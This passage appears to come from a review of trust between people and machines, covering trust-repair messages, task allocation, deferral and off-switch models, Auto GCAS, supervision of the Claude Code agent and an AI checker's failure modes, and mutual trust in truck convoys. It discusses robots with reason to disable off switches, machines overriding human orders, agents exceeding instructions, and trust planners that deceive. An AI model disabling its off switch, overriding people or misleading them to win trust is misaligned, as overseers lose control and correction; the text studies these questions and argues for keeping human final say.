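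| Message after a failure | If trust was high before | If trust was low before |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A planner that used these estimates to maximise trust would deny responsibility whenever trust was high. The researchers suggest using their model to adjust trust in real time, but they advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault.

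Sixteen people are too few to settle which message works best, and the results of other experiments conflict. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work in which denial did worse than saying nothing and apologies that accepted blame did better, but *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. A planner fitted to the navigation results might blame outside factors even when the machine was at fault.

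Aiming for calibrated trust removes the incentive to make people trust the machine more than it deserves. The 2023 shaping method can aim for calibrated trust by rewarding movement towards a chosen level, but someone has to know the right level. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried to correct the mistakes caused by very high or low trust. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

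In a study by Srinivasan and Thomason, an assistant gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. For doctors and for laypeople answering science questions, the supporting reasons reduced wrongful rejection at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the reasons for doubt reduced wrongful acceptance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Giving supporting reasons every time was less helpful and made the doctors less accurate. But the method relied on people rating their trust after every question. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer very high or low trust from behaviour instead, their predictions were not accurate enough, a serious problem for a planner that has to work without ratings.

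In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose a third aim, which they call trust satisficing. They argue that trust only has to be good enough for the task, and that what counts as good enough changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than a drone flying near civilians. When trust is too low, the robot can try to raise it, or the team can give a person more control so that less trust is needed. When the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, the robot can lower trust by warning people of its limits.

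Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time and a person's trust in it is 0.5. A robot that maximises trust would try to raise that figure towards 1, and one that calibrates trust would aim for 0.7. A satisficing robot aims only for as much trust as the task needs. If the task needs 0.4, it can leave the person's trust alone, so it interferes less than the other two. If the task needs 0.9, the robot should not try to raise trust that far, because it succeeds only 70% of the time. It should give the person more control instead. Aiming for sufficient trust is therefore safe only if the machine's trustworthiness sets an upper limit. The proposal is still a framework, and nobody has yet tested it as a complete planner.

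### Influence and manipulation

Designers have good reasons to let machines influence trust. Too little trust led people in Chen's experiments to stop a robot from moving a glass that it would not have dropped, and too much trust can be worse. A machine can't avoid influencing trust, since its choice to start with the glass or the bottles affects people either way. Modelling trust can also make a robot easier to understand. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, found that robots that expect people to read their actions as rational may exploit that belief, but their actions may also communicate more and involve people more.

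The objection is that a planner treats honest and misleading influence alike if they have the same effect on behaviour. Moving the bottles first gives people real evidence of the robot's skill, while dropping them on purpose gives false evidence, even though it leads to the right decision about the glass. The person may then carry bottles that the robot could have carried safely, and if they discover the trick, they will no longer know which failures are real. Chen's simulation ends when the table is clear, so it leaves out these later problems.

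True evidence can also mislead people. A robot that drops most glasses could move three bottles perfectly to persuade someone to let it take the glass. To influence trust honestly, the robot therefore has to give evidence that leads the person to the right conclusion about the task ahead.

It also helps to ask whether the influence would still work if the robot explained it. The robot could say "I'll start with the bottles so you can see how I handle them" without weakening the effect, but saying "I'm advising against the gear because I expect you to do the opposite" would defeat the purpose. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a milder deception, a message telling people with low trust that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra work. The message did not noticeably improve their decisions, whereas a real pause to think did help people whose trust was high.

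A designer who wants to rule out deception can remove false statements from the actions the planner may choose. For example, a delivery robot could deny a mistake only when its records showed that something else was at fault. This restriction is more reliable than a bonus for trust, because a large enough gain on the task can always outweigh a bonus.

If people really did the opposite of what a distrusted robot advised, an honest robot would send more of them into danger without gear. It could reduce that danger by showing them its camera images, which they could judge without trusting its advice. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends judging success by whether people delegate, check and intervene when they should, and not by their approval alone. By that measure, a robot can still be doing its job well when its honest warning lowers people's trust in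 it.

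## Deciding whether the human or the machine should act

The convoy's designers can divide decisions between the driver and the follower in three ways. They can assign each task entirely to one party, such as motorway driving to the follower and city driving to the driver. They can have the follower propose each action and wait for the driver's approval. Or they can let one party act freely while the other watches and can override it. Approval takes up the driver's time at every decision. An override doesn't interrupt anyone until it is used, but it works only if the party that holds it notices the problem in time.

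### Assigning whole tasks

Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, use the capability model described earlier, in which trust is the probability that a party's capabilities meet a task's requirements. For each task, the robot calculates the expected reward from giving it to the person and from doing it itself:

expected reward = trust × reward for success − (1 − trust) × penalty for failure − cost of using that party

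The robot assigns each task to whichever party has the higher expected reward, so the person doesn't have to plan the work as well as do it. Ali and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams finished 10% sooner when the robot assigned the tasks than when the person did.

In the simulation, each task requires two unnamed capabilities. The person's levels are 0.55 and 0.75, and the robot's are 0.70 and 0.40. Harder tasks earn larger rewards. Using the robot costs a quarter of the reward for success, using the person costs two-thirds of it, and failure carries no penalty. The table shows how the rule handles three tasks once the robot knows the person's levels.

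| Levels required | Reward for success | Expected reward, robot | Expected reward, person | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.13 | Robot |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.14 | 0.18 | Person |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.53 | Robot |

With these costs, the person gets a task only if the robot's trust in them exceeds its trust in itself by more than 0.42. The robot knows its own capabilities, so its trust in itself is always 0 or 1. It therefore keeps every task it can do, even those the person can do equally well. It also takes the tasks that neither can do, because its failures have a lower cost.

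Ali and colleagues compared their method with random assignment and with a rule by Tsarouchi and colleagues, which gives each task to the cheapest party that can do it and discards tasks that nobody can do. The table gives the median of ten simulated runs of 500 tasks. Total reward is a percentage of what the team would have earned if every task had succeeded.

| Method | Starting information about the person | Tasks completed | Total reward |
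|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial trust | Correct | 80% | 47% |
| Tsarouchi's rule | Correct | 79% | 38% |
| Random | None | 66% | 10% |
| Artificial trust | None, learned from results | 77% | 41% |
| Tsarouchi's rule | Both levels overestimated by 0.1 | 79% | 38% |

The trust-based method's lead over Tsarouchi's rule comes largely from the scoring. When both had correct information, they completed almost the same share of tasks. But Ali and colleagues counted each discarded task as a failure and penalized it as if the person or the robot, chosen at random, had attempted it. If there had been no penalty for leaving an impossible task undone, Tsarouchi's rule would probably have scored higher.

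The results are better evidence that the robot can learn what a person can do while the team works. It started with no information and still completed 77% of the tasks. Its estimates were rough after the person had done five tasks and fairly close after 40. However, the tests used only a simulated person, who never learned, tired or disagreed with an assignment.

Leaving out the penalty for failure can also change who should act. Suppose success earns 10 points. Using the robot subtracts 1 point and succeeds 90% of the time, while using the person subtracts 4 and succeeds 99% of the time. Without a penalty, the expected reward is 8 for the robot and 5.9 for the person, so the robot should do the task. If each failure subtracts another 50 points, the expected rewards fall to 3 and 5.4, so the person should do it. Ali and colleagues advise caution about omitting the penalty where a failure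 could injure someone.

A person's trust in the robots can also guide assignments. *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion planning* (2018) describes a system that tracks a supervisor's trust in each of several robots and, after a robot completes an action, prompts the supervisor to decide whether to reassign its task. *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compared four trust models with a method that ignores trust, and found that using trust generally led to better outcomes in teams of ten people and ten robots than in smaller teams. A likely reason is that a large team offers more alternatives when one member is a poor choice.

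### A rule for deferring

Assigning a whole task to the human or the machine works badly if the right choice depends on details that emerge during the task. The machine may be able to handle motorway driving in general but be unsure about overtaking a particular lorry. It can then act alone, defer to the driver or decide not to overtake.

Suppose overtaking gains G points if it is a good idea and loses G if it is a bad one. The software estimates the probability that it is good as p. The driver judges correctly with probability r, whether the action is good or bad, and the driver's errors are independent of the software's. The three choices then have these expected values:

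- acting alone: pG − (1 − p)G = G(2p − 1)
- deferring: prG − (1 − p)(1 − r)G = G(p + r − 1)
- stopping: 0

Deferring yields a gain of G when the driver approves a good action and a loss of G when the driver approves a bad one. It is better than acting alone when r is greater than p, and better than stopping when p + r is greater than 1.

Suppose G = 10, p = 0.6 and r = 0.9. Out of 100 proposals, 60 would be good and 40 bad. If the machine acted on all of them, it would earn 600 − 400 = 200 points, or 2 per proposal. If it deferred to the driver, the driver would approve 54 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones, which would earn 540 − 40 = 500 points, or 5 per proposal.

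Asking also takes the driver's attention. In this example, deferring is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 3 points. If p were 0.89, the penalty would have to be less than 0.1 points, so a machine that is nearly as reliable as its supervisor should rarely ask about minor matters.

Serious risks change the rule. If a bad action loses L points instead of G, deferring beats acting alone when:

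r ÷ (1 − r) > pG ÷ ((1 − p)L)

Suppose overtaking safely gains 10 points, a mistake loses 100, and the software is 95% sure that overtaking is safe. Deferring to the driver is then better than acting alone if the driver is right more than about 66% of the time. If the driver is right 80% of the time, deferring gains 6.6 points on average and acting alone gains 4.5. The driver should have a veto despite being less reliable than the software, because the few disasters the driver prevents would lose more points than the driver gives up by turning down safe chances to overtake.

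The rule also assumes that the driver is equally good at recognising good and bad actions. A driver who approves everything judges 60 of the 100 proposals correctly, but deferring to them gives the same result as the machine acting alone. A single accuracy figure can therefore make a supervisor look useful even if they never stop an action.

### When the estimates are wrong

The software has to apply the rule using its own estimates of p and r, which may be wrong. Suppose the true values are still 0.6 and 0.9, but the software estimates p, its chance of being right, as 0.95. It calculates that acting alone is worth 9 points and deferring 8.5, so it overtakes without asking. At the true values, acting alone is worth 2 points and deferring 5.

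Underrating the driver causes the same mistake. If the software estimates p correctly but puts the driver's accuracy at only 55%, it values deferring at 1.5 points and acting alone at 2, so it again acts alone and gives up 3 points on average. This could easily happen if it misclassified the driver's caution as incompetence.

Overriding the human can be a bad policy even when the software's estimates are fairly accurate. Suppose the true value of p is 0.95 in 10 out of 100 cases and 0.6 in the other 90. The software classifies all 10 high-p cases correctly but misclassifies 9 of the low-p cases as high. It therefore acts alone 19 times, including 9 times when it should have deferred. Compared with deferring, each correct decision to act alone gains half a point and each mistaken one loses 3 points. The software gains 5 points and loses 27, so the team would do better if the software always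 deferred.

The software overrides the driver only when its confidence is high, so it is overconfident in a disproportionate share of those cases. A test of its average accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Testers would need to separately check the cases in which it would have overridden the driver.

### The off-switch game

A human can keep the final say over a robot only if the robot leaves the means of stopping it intact. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has reason to leave its off switch alone. Even a robot with no survival instinct could have reason to disable the switch, because being switched off would keep it from completing almost any task.

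In this model, the robot can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain how much the action is worth to them. The person knows this value but cannot fully describe it in advance.

If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. In the deferral rule, r is then 1, so waiting is worth pG. This is better than acting by G(1 − p), the expected loss that the person prevents, and better than switching off by pG. With G = 10, waiting beats acting by 4 points when p is 0.6 and by 0.1 when p is 0.99. Once the robot is certain, waiting has no advantage, and any chance of human error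 makes bypassing the person look better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allow for human error. In this version, people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve. The advantage of waiting is:

variance × responsiveness − size of the average × chance of a correction

The variance measures how uncertain the robot is about the action's value, and the average is its best estimate of that value. Responsiveness is how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. A correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's estimate. The term after the minus sign is the robot's expected loss if corrections happened at random, as when lightning cuts the power. Waiting for the person to decide is better when their decisions are informative enough to outweigh this loss.

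A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool illustrates the opposite case. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler pressing an off switch would be almost no evidence of whether the car was driving badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that giving the toddler the switch would be irresponsible.

A designer could try to keep a robot correctable by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

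Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the result beyond bell curves to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A robot with bad estimates of these would still choose badly.

The original game has only one round, and the robot's only source of information about what the person wants is their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, a robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

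### Whether to follow an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot doesn't know the person's preferences, but it can infer them from past orders and may disobey. The paper measures the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the average extra reward it gains compared with always obeying.

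"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if people sometimes give poor orders, a robot that has a correct model of the person and infers their preferences as well as possible does better than one that always obeys. Over time, the robot learns to follow only the orders that serve those preferences. When a person makes more mistakes, the robot's eventual advantage is larger, but it takes longer to learn because each order reveals less about what the person prefers.

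Route choice shows both the benefit and the risk of letting software override a driver's orders. Suppose a driver orders the coast road on 80 trips and the inland road on 20. If the 20 inland orders were slips, software that always took the coast road would be right on all 100 trips, and obedient software on only 80. But the driver could have given the same orders because strong wind made the coast road dangerous for a tall truck on those 20 trips, and the software's model doesn't include wind. Obedient software would then be right on all 100 trips, and software that always took the coast road on only 80.

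Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model of a person left out some of the features that person cared about. The robot obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient, but it still eventually gained the full advantage over one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether drivers care about wind should therefore include it in the model.

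How the robot infers preferences matters too. A robot that uses maximum likelihood estimation adopts whichever preferences best explain the person's orders. It follows the first order at least as readily as any other robot that infers preferences from orders. It also makes the same choices if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, provided the person's errors follow the assumed pattern. The theoretically optimal robot has neither guarantee. Milli and colleagues note that real people's errors don't truly follow this pattern.

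A robot can check whether its model of what a person cares about is adequate by obeying the first ten orders regardless. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. With an adequate model, it nearly always would. If it often would have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. In simulations where the model lacked relevant features, this robot did better than one without the check, and it did equally well when nothing was missing.

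### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

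| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which earns an average of 1 point. The best policy overall is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and wait only with modern code, which earns 1.75 points. A perfectly rational user who shares the assistant's goals would therefore earn more if the assistant sometimes acted without waiting for approval.

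The assistant does better here because the user also learns from its decision to wait. If it waits only when the code is modern, the user can tell which kind of code it is and refuse it on version 1.0, where it would crash the computer.

It would work better still if the assistant could send a short message telling the user which type of code it had. The user could then make the right choice in all four cases, earning an average of 2 points, and would always have the final say. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it knows, or if the person already knows everything relevant that it knows.

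Garber and colleagues, however, construct games in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant wait less often under the best policy. In one game, a user who can see only the first digit of the version number does best if the assistant always waits, which earns an average of 1 point. If the user can see the full number, the best policy earns an average of 1.33 points, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. Allowing the assistant to send more messages can also make it wait less if the messages still can't convey everything it knows.

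Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist but leave open how common they are in practice. They assume that there is a single round, that the person is rational, that both sides share the same payoff, and that the act of deciding does not reduce it. They also warn that the payoff may not include everything the person wants. The user might accept a lower average payoff to know that no code ever runs without permission.

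### Why people should keep the final say

In all these models, a machine should sometimes act against a person's wishes or without asking. But the machine uses its own estimates to decide when to do so, and one error can distort both its choice of action and its decision to override the person. If the software's model leaves out wind, it will choose the coast road and also conclude that the driver's order to avoid that road was a mistake. The driver's objection is the best evidence that the model is missing a feature, but a machine that is confident in its model would discount it.

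A wrongly obedient machine is also easier to correct than a wrongly disobedient one. If the machine obeys a driver and the route is poor, the driver can give a different order next time, but if it ignores the driver's orders, the driver may have no way to fix the problem. Milli and colleagues argue that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, though they want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey.

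A machine that always obeyed people would let preventable accidents happen, because people get tired, give careless orders and sometimes lose consciousness. The toddler's car shows that some people should not have control at all. Its designers can decide in advance that a small child may not switch it off, and give the switch to a parent or a remote operator, so the car doesn't have to make that judgement during the journey.

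Designers can handle other exceptions the same way. They can define in advance when the machine may override a person, test those cases separately, and let someone outside the machine change the list. The machine still acts on its own readings, but it can't expand its authority just because its confidence has risen.

### Ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft already carry a system that overrides people in one such situation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Strong acceleration can make pilots faint or lose their sense of direction, and a pilot absorbed in a target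 may not notice the ground.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Waiting until the last moment keeps it out of the pilot's way and gives it better evidence that the pilot needs help. Suppose the pilot is incapacitated in one steep dive in 1,000, and an alert pilot waits this long to pull up in one dive in 10,000. The chance that the pilot is incapacitated is then 0.1% at the start of a dive, but about 91% if the aircraft is still diving at the last moment.

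Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a case in which an F-16 pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. An automated system detected the imminent crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright. If the system had waited for the pilot's decision, the pilot could not have responded. According to Defence Blog, the system has a pilot override function, so a conscious pilot can still overrule it.

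Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest count available. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, and states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system, and the counts leave out how often it took over unnecessarily. But in each save the aircraft would probably have hit the ground without the system, so the evidence for this narrow override is much stronger than the evidence for a general power to overrule pilots.

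A course that will hit the ground is also unusually easy to recognize as a mistake, because a pilot almost never wants to crash and the system can calculate the aircraft's path from its speed, height and direction. The follower has no comparably simple test for whether a driver's choice of route is a mistake.

### How people supervise a coding agent

AI agents that write software give people all three kinds of control. A user of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can assign it a task, approve its actions one at a time, or let it work and interrupt it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' choices vary with experience.

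| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users approve all actions automatically | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which users interrupt the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent. The newer users in the first row had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and the experienced ones about 750. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each action before it happens and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder put more weight on how small the rise in interruptions was. Both readings fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but stays below one turn in ten.

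The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer monitoring. A turn that doesn't pause for approval can run longer, which leaves more time for an interruption. The comparison also may not show how individuals change, because people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Users may also interrupt for reasons other than distrust. The most common reason was to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

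Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across new model releases, so greater capability is probably not the only cause. Claude also limited its own autonomy by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude may not ask at the right moments.

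A later experiment tested whether people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

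Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But according to Anthropic, real users approve 97% of permission requests and spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not in itself a mistake. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time without preventing any harm.

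The results also show that people and machines may not err independently, although the deferral rule assumes they do. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

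Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which a model checked the agent's actions and could block them. The checker saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve something. If it blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, control returned to the user. In early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

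Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and people may use the two modes for different work. Anthropic also sells the product and ran the comparison itself, so outside replication would be valuable.

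People are more likely to say no when an agent asks about larger decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan lets them correct the goal before the work starts, and they have far fewer plans than permission requests to read.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Suppose a good change gains 10 points, a bad one loses 1,000, and each change has a 1% chance of being bad. Without review, a change loses 0.1 points on average. A reviewer who approves every good change and catches 90% of the bad ones raises the average to a gain of 8.9 points. A reviewer who catches only 5%, as testers did late in a session, raises it to a gain of 0.4. Companies that want the larger gain therefore have to limit how many other requests the reviewer must approve first.

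## Putting both directions into one model

Suppose the convoy's driver brakes sharply for no obvious reason. The follower lowers its trust in the driver and drops back. The driver notices the wide gap, suspects a fault and starts watching the mirrors instead of the road. The driving gets worse, so the follower drops back further. To predict this, a model has to let the driver's trust and the follower's trust affect each other.

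A model can cover both directions without linking them. The capability model, for example, works whether the trustor is a person or a machine. Researchers can run it once to predict the driver's trust in the follower and again to calculate the follower's trust in the driver. Each run uses only the trustee's successes and failures, so a fall in one trust value leaves the other unchanged. In a coupled model, one party's trust changes how that party behaves, which changes the other party's trust.

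In 2020, Alhaji and colleagues considered both a single model that serves both partners and two trust cycles that influence each other. They also suggested, without data to test it, that high trust on one side may call for lower trust on the other. For example, a robot may need to trust a person less when the person trusts it a great deal, presumably because someone who relies on a robot completely may stop paying attention.

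### Ten models of mutual trust

Vinanzi and colleagues found only ten models that track trust in both directions at once. All ten are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same trust values.

The capability model is a probabilistic model that does work in both directions. The review cites but doesn't classify the paper that introduced it. The review does classify the task-allocation method that Ali and colleagues built on the capability model. It lists that method as probabilistic, but only as artificial trust, since the robot is the only trustor.

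Wang, Saeidi and their coauthors built five of the ten. Four of these are for robots that a person controls from a distance.

| Year and robot | Inputs to the trust values | Task | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, underwater robot | Performance of the robot and the operator, and the system's fault rate | Holding a fixed position | Simulation |
| 2016, drone | Performance of the robot and the operator | Following a ground vehicle | Simulation, stability analysis and user questionnaires |
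| 2017, team of drones | Performance of the robots and the operator | Keeping formation while visiting checkpoints | Simulation |
| 2019, drone | Performance of the robot and the operator, and the operator's self-confidence | Following a ground vehicle | Simulation and user questionnaires |

The operator steers with a haptic controller, such as a joystick that pushes back against the hand. *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems* (2017) describes how computed trust sets the balance between the operator's commands and the robot's own. *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems* (Wang, 2018) outlines a version for several robots, in which human-to-robot trust determines which robot leads the team and robot-to-human trust determines how strongly the joystick pushes back. Adjusting the joystick's force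 in this way is meant to reduce the operator's workload.

The two trust values can affect each other through the task. If the drone performs badly, trust in it falls and the operator gets more control. A tired operator may then steer badly, which lowers the drone's trust in the operator.

Changing the controls in this way can make the system unstable. Signals between the operator and the robot arrive late, and the trust values keep changing how strongly each side affects the other, so a small push on the joystick could grow into violent shaking. *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, 2017) uses passivity theory to prevent this. A passive system never gives out more energy than it has taken in. If every part is passive, the connected system is too, so the joystick and the robot cannot drive each other into ever larger movements.

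This guarantee covers energy, not trust. A system can be perfectly steady while the drone greatly underrates its operator.

Later, *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) tested a controller of this type with 20 participants, who did a navigation task with a semi-autonomous system. The controller used trust in both directions to adjust the degree of automation continuously. Participants' workload was 14.3% lower, and the system's usability 9.9% higher, than with a controller that switched between fully manual and fully automatic. But the two controllers differed in more than their use of trust, so blending manual and automatic control gradually might have given the same benefit without any model of trust.

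### A model of the convoy

*Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, June 2026) models a human-led truck convoy and explicitly links the two trusts through the gap between the trucks. The follower's trust sets the gap, the gap affects the driver's trust, and the driver's trust affects how well they drive. The follower then updates its own trust based on the quality of the driving.

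All the trust values and scores run from 0 to 1. At each step, the model calculates:

- gap = minimum gap × (1 + κ × (1 − follower's trust))
- driver's score for the follower = 1 − γ × ((gap − expected gap) ÷ expected gap)²
- driving quality = 0.5 + 0.5 × driver's trust

Each party then moves a fifth of the way from its current trust towards the latest evidence:

- driver's next trust = 0.8 × driver's trust + 0.2 × driver's score for the follower
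- follower's next trust = 0.8 × follower's trust + 0.2 × driving quality

The gap gain κ (0.5) sets how much further back the follower drops when it distrusts the driver. The sensitivity γ (2) sets how much an unexpected gap bothers the driver. The minimum gap is the distance the trucks cover in one second, about 28 metres at 100 km/h. The driver expects a gap of 1.1 seconds on average, with random variation from step to step.

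Suppose both trust values are 0.6. The gap is then 1.2 seconds, close to what the driver expects, so the driver gives the follower a score of 0.98. The driving quality is 0.8. After one step, the driver's trust rises to 0.68 and the follower's to 0.64.

The driver dislikes a gap that is too small as much as one that is too large. A follower with complete trust leaves a gap of only one second, slightly less than the driver expects, so the driver can become more comfortable if the follower loses a little trust and widens the gap.

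Li and colleagues simulated two three-second scenarios. In the first, nothing went wrong and both trust values stayed close to 1. In the second, driving quality dropped to about 0.3 for half a second. The follower's trust fell to about 0.3, the gap grew from 28 metres to 37 or 38, and the driver's trust fell moderately.

The paper describes this as a negative loop that amplifies the original error. But in its simulation, both trust values recovered once the error ended. The paper leaves the possibility of lasting low trust to future work.

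The simulation also lets the gap change much faster than a real truck could change it. If the following truck braked hard, slowing by 5 metres per second every second, the gap would grow by only about 0.6 metres in half a second. A real driver would have little to notice before the error ended.

### Whether distrust can become permanent

The equations can show whether trust would ever stay low after an error. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, leave out the random variation and fix the expected gap at 1.1 seconds.

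Trust stays low only if the model has a low steady state, a pair of trust values that the next update leaves unchanged. Let *x* be the driver's missing trust, which is 1 minus their trust. In a steady state, the follower's missing trust is half of *x*, because driving quality runs only from 0.5 to 1. The gap is then 1 + κ*x* ÷ 2 seconds, and the driver's trust stays constant if:

*x* = 2 × ((κ*x* ÷ 2 − 0.1) ÷ 1.1)²

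With the published gain of 0.5, the steady state is *x* = 0.015, where the driver's trust is 0.985 and the follower's is 0.992. The equation has another solution above 10, but missing trust cannot exceed 1. Because there is only one possible steady state, both parties return to high trust after any brief error.

This is because the follower never drops back far enough to upset the driver. Even with no trust, it would leave a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the driver would still score it 0.74. If the driving quality stayed at 0.3, the driver's trust would settle at 0.90.

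A follower that reacts more strongly can get stuck. With a gain of 2, there are three steady states:

| | Driver's trust | Follower's trust | Gap | What happens after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 0.987 | 0.994 | 1.0 seconds | Trust returns to this state |
| Dividing point | 0.21 | 0.60 | 1.8 seconds | Trust moves away, up or down |
| Low trust | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 seconds | Trust returns to this state |

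The two trust values recover if both are above the dividing point and collapse if both are below it. If one is above and the other below, the result depends on how far each is from that point.

The length of an error can therefore determine whether trust recovers. Suppose the convoy starts in the high-trust state and the driving quality drops to 0.3. Trust eventually recovers if the error lasts six updates, but if it lasts seven, the driver's trust falls to zero and stays there even though the cause of the error has gone. The follower keeps a two-second gap because the driving is poor, and this large gap makes the driver distrust the follower, which keeps the driving poor.

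The low-trust state appears once the gain exceeds about 1.76. A gain of 2 is not extreme, since many drivers learn to leave at least two seconds between vehicles.

The outcome also depends on the gap the driver expects. If the driver expects 1.5 seconds instead of 1.1, a follower with a gain of 2 has only one steady state, with the driver's trust at 0.875 and the follower's at 0.94. The same follower could therefore get stuck with one driver and not with another. Designers could reduce the risk by asking drivers what gap they prefer or by limiting how far the follower drops back.

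Li and colleagues also recommend a dashboard message telling the driver that the follower has detected uncertain driving and is increasing the gap. Their equations don't include this message, so they cannot show whether it would help.

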